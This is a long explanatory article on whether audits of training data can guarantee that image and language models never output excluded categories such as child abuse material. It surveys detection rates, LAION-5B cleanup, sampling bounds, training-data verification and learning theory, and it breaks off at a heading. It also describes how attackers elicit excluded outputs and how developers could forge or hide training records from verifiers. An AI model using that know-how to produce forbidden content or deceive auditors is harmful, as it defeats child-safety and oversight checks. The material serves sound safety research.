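# Whether dataset audits can guarantee that a generative model never outputs an excluded category

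## The claim and what it would take to prove it

A generative model is a program that learns statistical patterns from many examples and uses them to produce new text, images or other data. Developers usually want to prevent some kinds of output entirely, such as sexual images of children, a film studio's characters or instructions for making a pathogen. One common precaution is a dataset audit, in which the developer searches the data for the excluded category before training and usually deletes whatever the search finds. The developer may match files against lists of known material, search by keyword, or use automatic classifiers or human reviewers. Many developers then treat the clean dataset as evidence about the finished model, reasoning that a model cannot output a category that is absent from its training data.

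Getty Images, a stock-photo company, has offered customers this reasoning since 2023. It trained its image generator only on its licensed creative pictures, leaving out the news photographs in which famous people and brands appear. In Axios' *New Getty AI image maker aims to be lawsuit-safe* (2023), chief executive Craig Peters said the tool won't draw a Nike sneaker because it doesn't know what Nike is. Ajao's *Creating a clean generative AI data set with Getty Images* reports that the company argues similarly about deepfakes, saying the model "has never seen a picture of Kamala Harris." *Generate new AI images or modify our creative imagery*, a current Getty product page, states that outputs "will not include recognizable characters, logos" and the like.

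Child-safety organisations are more cautious. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) lists cleaning training data as an essential step, but treats abuse material in the data as only "one avenue" to abusive output. According to the guidelines, some models can also produce such output by combining adult sexual content with ordinary pictures of children.

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) provides notation for stating the claim exactly. A concept is a yes-or-no property together with a labelling function L, which returns true for an image that shows the property and false for any other. A model M takes a prompt p and random noise z and returns an image M(p, z). The claim is that if L(x) is false for every x in the training data, then L(M(p, z)) is false for every p and z. The condition covers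 a finite list of files, which somebody could in principle check one by one, but the conclusion covers every input that anyone might ever try.

### Four conditions

To get from the clean dataset to the harmless model, a developer needs all of the following to hold.

1. Complete detection: the audit finds every instance of the category in the data it searches.
2. Complete coverage: the audit searches everything from which the model learned.
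3. No generation of absent categories: a model cannot produce what its training data lack.
4. Nothing supplied later: no further training, and no user, brings the category in after the audit.

Detecting an excluded category requires first deciding what belongs to it. Before Creţu and colleagues could search a dataset for children, they had to decide that paintings of children and pictures of part of a child's body both count. What belongs to a category can also change over time. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026), which deals with pairs of concepts that are harmless apart and harmful together, points out that a new meme or cultural association can make a previously safe combination harmful. A complete audit could therefore be incomplete a year later, even if the dataset hasn't changed.

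A test by Creţu and colleagues shows why the fourth condition is needed. They tried to generate a Pokémon character that was released after their image model was trained, and no prompt they tried produced it. After they fine-tuned the model, that is, trained it further on a small set of new pictures, it produced the character readily.

### How a model turns data into outputs

A text-to-image model of the Stable Diffusion type, the kind Creţu and colleagues studied, has three parts. The text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The autoencoder compresses a picture into a much shorter list of numbers, called a latent vector, and can turn a latent vector back into a picture. The denoising network generates new latent vectors. During training, the software compresses a captioned picture, adds random noise to its latent vector, and adjusts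 the network to better separate the noise from the picture, using the caption's embedding as a guide. After enough repetitions, the network can start from pure noise and a new prompt and remove the noise step by step, leaving a latent vector that the autoencoder decodes into a new picture.

Latent vectors are points in a latent space, where nearby points decode to similar pictures. The training pictures occupy scattered points in it. The network memorises some of them, but mostly it learns a general rule for moving from noise towards plausible points. This rule produces an output everywhere in the space, including places with no training picture.

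Developers rarely train all three parts from scratch. The standard practice, according to Creţu and colleagues, is to train the denoising network and freeze the text encoder and the autoencoder, which were already trained on other data. Newer designs use a transformer, the architecture behind language models, as the denoising network, but still keep the other parts frozen. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained an image transformer of 1.2 billion parameters and paired it with a frozen text encoder of about two billion. An audit of the captioned pictures doesn't cover the text used to train the encoder, so coverage is incomplete unless someone has audited that text too.

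A language model works on text alone. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next in each passage. To write, the program draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it and repeats. Inside the model, too, words and passages correspond to points in a space where related meanings lie close together. The usual last step of the calculation gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero, however small. Multiply those probabilities along a sentence, and every sentence that one can spell with the vocabulary has some probability, including all the sentences that an auditor took out. (Many systems cut off the unlikeliest tokens, which makes some sentences impossible after a given prompt, though they may be possible after another.)

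### Interpolation, composition and extrapolation

*Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) uses a toy example, pictures of hearts and squares of various sizes, to distinguish three ways in which a model may have to go beyond its training data. If the data contain small and large hearts, a medium heart requires interpolation. If they contain small hearts and large squares, a large heart requires composition, because the data include hearts and large shapes but no large hearts. If all the hearts are small or medium, a large one requires extrapolation.

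Schott and colleagues assume that a fixed rule, x = g(y), produces each image x from a list of attributes y, much as a graphics program draws a shape from its settings. The possible attribute values form a box, with one axis each for size, colour, position and so on. Training pictures fill only part of this box, called the training support. A successful audit leaves a hole where the excluded category would be. The hole may lie between filled parts, in a corner where every single value occurs elsewhere in the data, or beyond the range of the data. In all three cases, the audit shows that no training picture came from the hole, but it doesn't show what a trained network does there, which may differ from case to case.

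Some evidence favours the developer. Schott and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models, using 17 methods, to identify attributes in pictures, and accuracy generally fell on pictures of the kind left out of training. When an attribute's value was outside the training range, the models tended to guess close to the training average, for example by judging a very large heart shape to be medium-sized. But these models recognised pictures rather than generating them, and on one dataset of coloured shapes in a simple room they dealt fairly well with unseen values inside the training range and with new combinations of familiar values. Image generators can also produce new combinations. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) found that diffusion models trained on coloured shapes of different sizes learned to draw unseen combinations, starting with those closest to the training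 set.

Composition matters most for the gravest category, child sexual abuse material, which United States law defines by two elements, sexually explicit conduct and a person under 18. Creţu and colleagues note that a dataset can contain both elements in separate pictures without containing a single illegal picture, and an audit for illegal pictures would pass it.

### Removal and suppression

Researchers who study "machine unlearning", the attempt to make a trained model forget something, have run into the same gap between data and outputs. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two goals of unlearning. Removal takes away the influence of particular training examples on the model's parameters. Suppression keeps some kind of content out of the outputs. The most thorough form of removal is to delete the examples and train a new model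 from scratch, which much of the field calls the "gold standard". A developer who audits the data before training ends up in the same position without having to train twice. Bogen and colleagues argue that even this position gives no guarantee about outputs.

A developer can delete every occurrence of a phone number from the training data and retrain, and the model may still write that number, because it has learned from other numbers how phone numbers go. The problem is larger for dangerous chemistry, because formulas for toxic molecules follow from high-school chemistry, which nobody wants to delete entirely. Deleting enough to keep the model from working out the formulas would also remove knowledge that has nothing to do with poison. To exclude a character such as Spiderman, the developer must also decide whether people in Halloween costumes count.

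Another of their examples is CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licences, which can draw something very like Mickey Mouse. Its training data included personal photographs from places such as Disney World in which the character appears. The licence check established the copyright status of each photograph but did not remove the pictures of Mickey. The case is therefore evidence against complete detection, but it tells us little about whether a model can invent a character that was absent from its training data, and the phone number is a better example of that kind of invention.

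No dataset audit covers the information users supply in prompts. Bogen and colleagues describe how a prompt may reintroduce removed information, which the model can then reason about much as if it had been in the training data.

Removal and suppression are easy to confuse in practice. O'Brien (2023), in *Getty Images’ up to $1.8 trillion lawsuit about AI plagiarism*, watched Peters demonstrate Getty's new generator. Peters said that it "cannot produce" the pope in Balenciaga, and typed in a request for President Biden on a surfboard, which the tool refused. He said the tool automatically blocks requests for recognisable people or brands. This is suppression, and the refusal doesn't show what the model would have drawn without the filter. Bogen and colleagues observe that a filter probably has to learn from pictures of Spiderman to block him reliably, so the category that the developer kept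 out of the model comes back into the system through the filter.

### What "never" can mean

In the strict sense, "never" means that no combination of prompt and noise value produces the category. Creţu and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently establish this for a text-to-image model. The theory of what such models can do is too immature for a proof, and a test would have to cover every possible prompt and every noise value. For a language model that samples from its full vocabulary, the strict claim is false because every sentence has a nonzero probability.

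A developer might promise only that, for prompts from a stated set, the probability of an output in the excluded category stays below a stated bound. Friedrich and colleagues measure this kind of probability. They draw a prompt t from a distribution π and let the model generate a picture y. The unsafe rate is the probability that a classifier G labels the picture unsafe, written G(y) = 1. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing π and G. Their test set has 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 meant to elicit unsafe pictures, and a model may do very well on the harmless prompts and badly on the rest. A classifier that misses half of the unsafe pictures would make the measured rate roughly half the true one.

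The remaining reading comes from computer security and concerns effort: nobody obtains the category within a feasible number of attempts. Let r be the probability that a single attempt succeeds. Then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − r)^n, and the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − r)^n.

The query count Q is the smallest number of attempts that gives at least a 95% chance of one or more successes, where each attempt succeeds with probability r. Creţu and colleagues found a Q of 12 in one experiment on an image model trained without most pictures of children. The experiment used a harmless target in place of abuse material. A Q of 12 means that r was between about 22% and 24%. When r is small, Q is close to 3/r. A success rate of 1% gives a Q of 299, and a rate of one in a million gives about three million.

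Whether three million attempts is a lot depends on how long each one takes. Creţu and colleagues would call a model secure against a given attacker if t₁ + t₂ × Q is at least some long period (their example is 20 years), where t₁ is the time needed to modify the model and t₂ is the time needed to make and check one output. If the attacker doesn't modify the model and each output takes ten seconds, 20 years allows about 63 million attempts, so r would have to be below about one in 21 million. An attacker with a thousand machines could make that many attempts in about a week. The formula also treats attempts as independent and equally likely to succeed, and attackers who learn from their failures will need fewer.

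### Why audits carry so much weight

For most categories, a developer could test the model's outputs instead of auditing the dataset. Sexual images of children are different, because a test that elicits them produces illegal material. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) explains that German law penalises generating and possessing such material as well as distributing it. Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* accordingly describes testing that uses only lawful content. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reported that US federal law gave no protection to companies and researchers who wanted to test models for such material.

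A dataset audit matters more when the developer publishes the model's parameters. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's filters, and Bogen and colleagues point out that such a model cannot include system-level guardrails. The training data is then one of the few things the developer could control.

Researchers who still want measurements have to test substitute concepts. Creţu and colleagues ruled out experiments on real abuse material for legal and ethical reasons, so they asked their models for children wearing glasses. They chose glasses because glasses, like nudity, can change how recognisable a person is and whether the person looks like a child. Such a test can show that a model combines two concepts even after a filter has removed most examples of one. Researchers have to assume that the forbidden pair would behave the same way, because the law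 prevents anyone from checking directly.

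## What audits of training data find and miss

Many audits combine several search methods, but every method misses something, and for some of them researchers have measured how much.

### Hash matching

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of abuse images that their analysts have identified, so a developer can check a dataset against these lists without looking at the images. Cryptographic hashes such as MD5 change completely when one bit of the file changes, so they find only exact copies. Perceptual hashes such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA are similar for images that look similar, so they can also find resized or recompressed copies if the developer allows enough difference between hashes when matching them. Neither kind finds new images that analysts haven't listed.

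The best-documented case is LAION-5B, an index of about 5.85 billion links to captioned pictures on the public web. The nonprofit LAION filtered it for illegal content before releasing it, and developers used parts of it to train the Stable Diffusion image models. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched for child sexual abuse images that the filters had missed. According to the AI Incident Database, he submitted links that LAION's own classifier had marked as not safe for work to PhotoDNA, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that runs Canada's tipline for such material, checked the matches. He found more candidates by looking for pictures similar to those already found. 404 Media reported that he counted 3,226 suspected instances and that outside organisations validated 1,008 of them.

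The true number may well be higher. If LAION's classifier had scored an abuse image as harmless, the image would not have gone to PhotoDNA by this route. A developer who downloaded the pictures in 2022 could also have trained on some that had disappeared from the web by the time Thiel looked. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) also said that there were almost certainly more such images.

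LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, the following August. To clean the dataset, LAION (2024) obtained 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian Centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and another 3,114 from Thiel. It compared these with hashes it had computed from the LAION-5B pictures in early 2023, and removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Thiel's partners had validated.

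What a hash audit finds depends heavily on its list of hashes. The British charity's 2.2 million hashes matched 18 entries, the Canadian list of 14 million matched 1,129, and Thiel's short list matched 1,714, with some entries matching more than one list. A developer with only the British list would have found fewer than 1% of the links that LAION removed and, after removing those, could truthfully have reported that no match remained. The two charities' lists together account for at most 1,147 of the 2,236 links, so at least 1,089 came from Thiel's list alone. A probable reason is that LAION could find only exact matches to the charities' hashes, whereas Thiel had found altered copies by using perceptual hashing.

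LAION certifies that Re-LAION-5B contains no links to suspected abuse material that the two charities knew of by July 2024. Matching against the charities' lists supports that claim. LAION also calls 2,236 an upper bound on the suspected links in the original dataset, because many of them are probably dead, but this bound covers only material that was already on the lists. LAION concludes that current filters alone cannot guarantee protection in web-scale collections. As a precaution, it removed about 65 million more pairs with both a very high "unsafe" score and suspicious keywords. A stricter edition leaves out 176 million pairs.

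In 2025, Amazon checked data gathered for AI training against hashes of known child sexual abuse images and removed the matches before training. It said it had chosen an over-inclusive threshold, with "a high percentage of false positives." *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Star, reported that the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024, and that most came from Amazon. Google and OpenAI also found suspected abuse material in their training data, while Anthropic said it had not reported any from its own.

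No one outside Amazon knows how many of its hits were real. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn relays the centre's complaint that the reports included neither the files nor their hash values. She adds that for half a year the public believed 380,000 of the reports concerned AI-generated images, when none did. A loose threshold makes sense for a developer who would rather delete too much than too little, but it still catches only pictures that resemble something on the list.

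Abuse images have also turned up in the data behind detection tools. NudeNet is a collection of more than 700,000 pictures that researchers use to train nudity detectors. In 2025 analysts at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found nearly 680 pictures in it that they knew or suspected to be abuse images or other harmful images of minors, according to the charity's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*. The collection had been available for download since June 2019, and more than 250 academic works had cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it. The analysts did not search for abuse images that were new to them, so this count is also a minimum.

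### Keywords and classifiers

A developer can look for pictures that are on no list by searching the captions or classifying the pictures with software. Creţu and colleagues benchmarked more than 20 such methods for one category, children, which they considered less ambiguous than "sexually explicit conduct". They used two collections of captioned web pictures, CC3M (about 2.3 million pictures) and LAION-Face (34.3 million pictures of faces from an earlier LAION index). Human annotators labelled 10,000 pictures from CC3M and 2,000 from LAION-Face, and the researchers left out the few on which the annotators disagreed.

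Keyword search is the cheapest method. The longest of the team's three lists had 556 terms, including misspellings and emojis. Such a search flags some captions wrongly, since "brat" also matches "celebration". It also misses pictures of children because many captions don't mention the child, and no list of terms can fix that. Even DeepSeek-V3, a large language model that judged the captions by their meaning, found only about three fifths to two thirds of the pictures of children.

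Software that analyzes the pictures themselves does better. Some programs estimate the age of each face, and others are vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in words. The table gives the method with the highest detection rate for each kind of input. The false alarm rate is the share of pictures without a child that the method flags, and precision is the share of flagged pictures that show a child.

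| Dataset | Input | Method | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Caption | DeepSeek-V3 | 58.8% | 5.9% | 66.7% |
| CC3M | Picture | LLaVA-7B | 87.9% | 10.9% | 62.0% |
| CC3M | Both | LLaVA-7B plus keywords | 93.9% | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| LAION-Face | Caption | DeepSeek-V3 | 67.5% | 7.0% | 56.5% |
| LAION-Face | Picture | Amazon Rekognition | 86.1% | 7.1% | 62.2% |
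| LAION-Face | Both | Rekognition plus DeepSeek-V3 | 92.4% | 13.3% | 48.5% |

The combined methods flag a picture if either of their parts does, so they miss only what both parts miss, but they raise every false alarm that either part raises. On CC3M, the last six percentage points of detection came with three times as many false alarms.

Caetano and colleagues reported a detection rate of 99.0% for a vision-language model. Creţu and colleagues think this may be too optimistic, because the evaluation did not count drawn or painted children and tested detection only on pictures whose captions contained words such as "children" or "family".

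A detection rate can be turned into an estimate of what remains after filtering. One multiplies the number of files by the share that belong to the category and by the share of those that the detector misses. In CC3M, about 41.9% of the pictures show people, 16.9% of those show a child, and the best detector misses 6.1% of the children:

2,267,817 × 0.419 × 0.169 × 0.061 ≈ 9,800.

Only about 7% of the pictures show a child, but the filter removed 27.2% of the dataset and still missed about 9,800 pictures of children.

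The best detector for LAION-Face was too expensive to run on the whole dataset. It would have cost about $23,400 in fees, and taken thousands of days if it handled one picture at a time. The team used the CC3M detector instead, which kept eight high-end graphics processors busy for nine days and found 87.3% of the children in the labelled sample. About 11.9% of the pictures in that sample show a child, so the estimate is

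34,325,695 × 0.119 × 0.127 ≈ 519,000.

The estimate of how many pictures of children remain in the data is uncertain because it rests on a labelled sample with 237 such pictures, of which the detector missed about 30. Given sampling error alone, the true detection rate could be between about 82.5% and 91%, which would leave roughly 370,000 to 715,000 such pictures in the data.

Commercial image models learn from much larger collections. LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, has about two billion pairs. If 7% of its pictures showed children and a filter missed 6.1% of those, about 8.5 million would remain. The best detectors took 0.17 seconds per picture on CC3M and 7.5 seconds on LAION-Face, so checking two billion pictures one at a time would take between 10 and 476 years. A developer that runs the software itself on thousands of processors can shorten this a great deal, but some commercial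 services limit how fast customers can send requests. For a large company, running the filter is probably a smaller obstacle than the pictures it misses.

Newer classifiers may miss less. One from OpenAI (2026) recognises child sexual abuse images directly, and its model card lists known limitations.

### Random samples

People can often judge a difficult picture better than software can, but they can look at only a small part of a large dataset. Suppose that a share p of the files belongs to the excluded category, and that reviewers check n files at random and recognise every instance they see. The probability that they find nothing is (1 − p)^n. To get an upper 95% bound on p after a clean sample, one looks for the value at which a clean sample would have had only a 5% chance:

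(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n.

If reviewers check a million random image-text pairs from LAION-5B and find no examples of the excluded category, the statistical rule of three implies, with 95% confidence, that its share of the dataset could still be as high as three in a million. In a dataset of 5.85 billion pairs, that is about 17,500 instances.

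Thiel's count shows that even a large random sample can miss an excluded category entirely. If LAION-5B held exactly the 3,226 suspected instances that he found, a random sample of a million files would contain 0.55 of them on average and would have a 58% chance of containing none. To rule out even a single instance with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to look at 95% of the files, or more than 5.5 billion pictures. At one picture per second without a break, this would take 176 years.

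Reviewers will find more examples of the excluded category if they look where it is likely to be, as Thiel did when he began with links marked unsafe. But the rule of three then bounds the category's frequency only in the part of the dataset they sampled from.

### How many missed examples matter

Examples that an audit misses would be harmless if there were too few of them for a model to learn from. In *How Many Images Does It Take?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025) studied how many pictures of a person or an art style an image model must see before it can imitate them. For each celebrity, politician or artist, they estimated the number of pictures in the training data, prompted the model with the name, and measured how closely the generated pictures resembled the training pictures. They then sorted the names by picture count and used a statistical method to locate the first jump in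 resemblance. This "imitation threshold" lay between 200 and 700 pictures, depending on the model and the kind of subject. An earlier version of the paper (2024) also had some lower estimates, such as 112 for classical art styles in one Stable Diffusion model.

If 200 missed pictures were safe for every category, a developer could calculate the detection rate needed. To leave only 200 pictures of children, a filter would have to find 99.88% of the roughly 160,000 in CC3M, or 99.995% of the roughly 4.1 million in LAION-Face. The best detectors in the benchmark are far below both rates.

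There is also reason to doubt that 200 pictures is safe. Verma and colleagues compared different people in existing models rather than training models on different numbers of pictures of the same person, which would have been very expensive. People differ in more than their picture counts. Cacee Cobb appears in 706 training pictures, well above the threshold for celebrities, but the model imitated her poorly, perhaps because she is alone in only six of them. When 15 participants rated generated pictures of 40 celebrities, their judgements agreed with the threshold in 82.5% of cases.

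The model imitated the actress Thandiwe Newton well, although the researchers had counted only 172 pictures of her. They had missed another 12,177 pictures whose captions used an older spelling of her name, Thandie. The text encoder represents the two spellings almost identically, so the model could use those pictures too. An auditor who searches captions for a character or person can make the same mistake and conclude that only a few pictures remain.

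A particular face or painting style is also an unusual category, because a model can hardly learn it from pictures of anything else. Children and glasses, however, appear separately in many permitted pictures, so the threshold for a picture of a child wearing glasses could be much lower than 200, possibly zero. Only experiments that remove one part of such a combination from the data and then test the outputs can settle this.

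### Which files the model learned from

Even a very good audit is of little use if the developer trained the model on other files, and an outsider usually has only the developer's word that the audited files were the ones used. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose that the developer give a trusted verifier a transcript of the training, consisting of the data, the code and the checkpoints (copies of the model's parameters saved at regular intervals). The verifier could then repeat the whole training and compare the results, but this would take about as much computation as the original training, so the researchers look for checks that require less.

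One check prevents a developer from training a model first and looking for a respectable dataset to report afterwards. The developer must compute a random seed from the hashes of all the training files, and this seed determines the model's starting parameters and the order in which it sees the data. Changing one bit of one file changes the seed and reshuffles the data, so a substitute dataset would no longer match the checkpoints.

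Another check uses the fact that a model fits the examples it has just seen a little better than other examples. Loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts an example. For an example d and a checkpoint W, the verifier calculates

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d.

If the developer used d in a stretch of training, M should jump at the next checkpoint and then slowly decline. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2, a small language model they trained themselves, and in the published Pythia models. The verifier needs to test only about 1% of the data, and these new checks take about 1.3% as much compute as training. When a stretch looks suspicious, the verifier repeats that part of the training and compares the parameters.

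For an excluded category, the main danger is that the developer also trained on files that it didn't report. The test with M can't find them, because the verifier doesn't have the files to test. Repeating the stretch of training that used them can reveal them. In one experiment, the researchers added 5% undeclared program code to a stretch of training, and the repeated parameters clearly differed from the reported ones. But repeating all of the training isn't practical, and the researchers concede that their checks would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches. They also consider it near certain that any practical check will miss a dataset that differs from the declared one in only a few examples. An excluded category can make up very little of a dataset, as in LAION's, where the 2,236 removed links were 0.000038% of the total.

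The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the data don't exist before training starts. A frozen text encoder would need its own transcript.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) raises a more basic objection to training records, concluding that they cannot formally prove that a particular example was absent. A model learns from small batches of examples, and each batch changes the parameters by the average of the changes its examples would produce individually. Two different batches can have almost the same average. A dishonest developer could therefore train on a batch that contains a forbidden file, look for a clean batch with nearly the same effect, and record the clean one instead. A verifier who repeated the step with the clean batch would arrive at nearly the same parameters. The verifier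 has to accept a near match because different hardware and software round numbers slightly differently.

Forgeries so far are not good enough to pass a careful check. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) compared the errors that forged batches leave with the rounding differences that arise when an honest verifier repeats a training step. The forgery errors were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier who sets the tolerance close to the normal rounding differences would notice them. An exact forgery may be possible in principle, since infinitely many batches can produce the same change to the model. But most of these contain impossible values, such as pixels outside the permitted range, and Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding a valid one may be computationally infeasible. Choi and colleagues add another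 obstacle by deriving the seed from the dataset, so that swapping files in the record would change the seed and therefore the order of all the data. A developer who wants to deceive a verifier would do better to train on a few extra files and leave them out of the record, which requires no forged batches.

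## Theorems on learning what to avoid from allowed examples alone

Suppose an audit finds every instance of the excluded category, and the developer trains the model only on the remaining files. Whether the model can still produce the category depends on how the training algorithm treats things that are missing from its data. Learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can infer from examples, has several theorems on this question.

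### The memorising generator

A clean dataset guarantees clean outputs if the generator simply stores its training files and returns one of them at random. Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models*, point out that such a program always produces valid data, but they dismiss it as overfitting rather than learning. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, give an even simpler example, a language model that only outputs "I am a language model" and so never outputs anything false.

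A generator that only reproduces its training files can output an excluded category only if the audit missed examples of it. The best filter that Creţu and colleagues tried on CC3M left about 9,800 pictures of children among roughly 1.65 million files, so a program that returned those files at random would show a child about once in 170 outputs.

A generative model that only reproduced its training data would be about as useful as a search engine over the same files. People want these models because they produce things that are not in the data, so absence from the data can't be treated as a sign that something is forbidden. An absent picture may belong to the excluded category, or it may be a harmless picture that nobody collected. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026), a paper on the limits of machine learning, describes this kind of evidence as one-sided because valid examples accumulate without any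 corrections.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, give a small example. One possible rule permits all strings of letters, and another permits only strings of even length. If an algorithm receives a million permitted strings, all of even length, both rules fit. Whichever rule the algorithm settles on, an adversary can announce that the other was correct. No fixed number of examples is enough to prevent this.

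If examples are drawn at random and odd strings are common under the wide rule, a long run of even strings would make that rule unlikely. But excluded categories are often so rare, as in LAION-5B, that their absence hardly changes a dataset's statistics. A training algorithm would have almost no evidence that such a category is off limits while other rare ones are allowed.

### Letting the algorithm ask

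Hanneke and colleagues studied what happens if the training algorithm, which they call the learner, can also ask questions. It receives random samples from a true distribution p, all of them valid. It can also submit any point x to an "invalidity oracle", which returns Inv(x) = 1 if x is invalid and 0 otherwise. The oracle could be a human reviewer or, for mathematical formulas, a program that checks whether they compile. From a given class of models Q, let q\* be the one that fits p best among those that never produce an invalid point. The learner has to find a distribution q with

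Loss(q) ≤ Loss(q\*) + ε₁ and Inv(q) ≤ ε₂,

where Loss(q) measures how badly q covers new samples from p, and Inv(q) is the probability that an output of q is invalid.

In the simplest illustration, the data are points in a plane, and each model in Q spreads its outputs evenly over a rectangle. The usual way to fit a model is to choose the one that gives the observed data the highest probability, which here is the smallest rectangle containing all the points. If the valid region is shaped like a thin L, most of this rectangle lies outside it, so most outputs are invalid. A rectangle inside one arm of the L would produce only valid outputs but miss the data in the other arm. The learner can't determine from the samples alone whether the empty part of the large rectangle is invalid or just unsampled.

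In a plane, a manageable number of questions to the oracle can settle this. Hanneke and colleagues prove that the number can become enormous in higher dimensions, using the following construction.

1. Each point is a list of d zeros and ones. One can think of each position as an attribute that a picture has or lacks.
2. Every training sample has a single 1, in a random position. All the attributes therefore occur in the data, but always alone.
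3. A hidden list y, with ones in a third of the positions, determines what is valid. Points with fewer than d/6 ones are always valid. Any other point is valid only if y also has a 1 wherever the point has one.
4. A model in Q selects some positions, fills them with random zeros and ones, and leaves the rest at 0. Its loss is the share of the possible training samples that it can't produce.

The best valid model selects exactly the positions where y has a 1. It can produce a third of the samples, so its loss is 2/3. Any model that comes within 1/(2d) of this loss must select at least d/3 positions, and if any of them is wrong, more than a quarter of its outputs are invalid. A learner that gets this close to the best loss with an invalid rate of at most a quarter therefore has to find y exactly.

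The training samples don't help, because a point with a single 1 is valid whatever y is. Questions about points with fewer than d/6 ones always get "valid", and questions about points with more than d/3 ones always get "invalid". For the remaining questions, Hanneke and colleagues show that there are e^(d/216) candidates for y with so little overlap that each "invalid" answer eliminates at most one. After half that many questions, the learner has no better than an even chance of having found y. There are only about 100 such candidates for d = 1,000, but about 10²⁰ for d = 10,000.

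The same problem arises with a category that combines two permitted elements, because nothing in the audited data indicates which combinations are forbidden.

The exponential lower bound applies only if the learner must return a model from Q. In another of the paper's examples, the true distribution always outputs 0, and every model in Q outputs 0 half the time and some other number i the other half. Only one value of i is valid, so a learner confined to Q must search for it in a range that may be infinite. Without that restriction, the learner can return the memorising generator, which here always outputs 0.

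Hanneke and colleagues prove that a learner with this freedom always needs only a moderate number of questions. Their algorithm fits the best model that gives zero probability to every point known to be invalid, draws samples from it, and submits them to the oracle. If they are all valid, it returns the model. Otherwise it adds the invalid points to its list and fits again. After too many rounds, it picks one of the fitted models at random and replaces any output that no later model could produce with a point known to be valid. The number of questions grows in proportion to log|Q|/(ε₁²ε₂), where |Q| is the number of models in the class, so reducing the permitted rate of invalid outputs by a factor of ten takes ten times as many questions.

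A dataset audit does not provide such an oracle. Someone would have to judge the half-trained model's outputs, including forbidden ones, which would be illegal if the excluded category were sexual images of children. The guarantee also never brings the rate of invalid outputs to zero. Hanneke and colleagues note that in practice nobody can be certain that a model's invalid rate is zero, although sampling a finished model's outputs can bound it.

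### When valid samples are enough

Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case*, observe that the hard construction depends on every model in Q putting much of its probability on outputs that never occur in the data. They consider the opposite case and find that the learner needs no oracle when Q contains the true distribution p and the learner uses log-loss, the standard training objective for language models.

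A short calculation shows why. Suppose that a model q produces invalid outputs at a rate above ε. All the samples come from the valid region, where q has less than 1 − ε of its probability. For a sample x from p, the average of the ratio q(x)/p(x) is therefore below 1 − ε, and for n independent samples the average of the product of these ratios is below (1 − ε)^n. This means that q fits the samples at least as well as p with a probability below (1 − ε)^n. The probability that any bad model in Q does so is below |Q| × (1 − ε)^n, which is at most δ once

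n ≥ (ln|Q| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many samples, the best-fitting model in Q has an invalid rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Rittler and Chaudhuri prove a bound that depends on ε in the same way.

This theorem is the most useful of these to a developer who relies on audits, since it needs only allowed examples and an ordinary training objective. But the number of examples is a problem. A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has up to 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so ln|Q| is about 11 billion. For an invalid rate of one in a million, the formula gives about 10¹⁶ examples, nearly two million times as many as LAION-5B has. That many are enough, but a real network may need far fewer. As a lower bound, Rittler and Chaudhuri show that with 1/(8ε) samples or fewer (125,000 for a rate of one in a million), any learner confined to Q will in some cases exceed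 the permitted rate with a probability of at least a quarter.

The assumption that Q contains p is also demanding, because it requires some setting of the network's parameters to match the data source exactly, with zero probability for everything the source never produces. A language model that gives every token a probability above zero has no such setting.

Rittler and Chaudhuri also found that the learner can ask the oracle fewer questions when the valid region has a simple shape. They measure the complexity of the possible regions by their VC dimension D, the largest number of points that such regions can divide into valid and invalid in every possible way. For rectangles in a plane, D is 4. If the models that fit well already produce a reasonable share of valid outputs, roughly D/ε₂ questions are enough. The method uses the answers to estimate the valid region, then restricts the fitted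 model to it. But a category such as "characters owned by a film studio" is unlikely to have such a simple boundary.

### Generation in the limit

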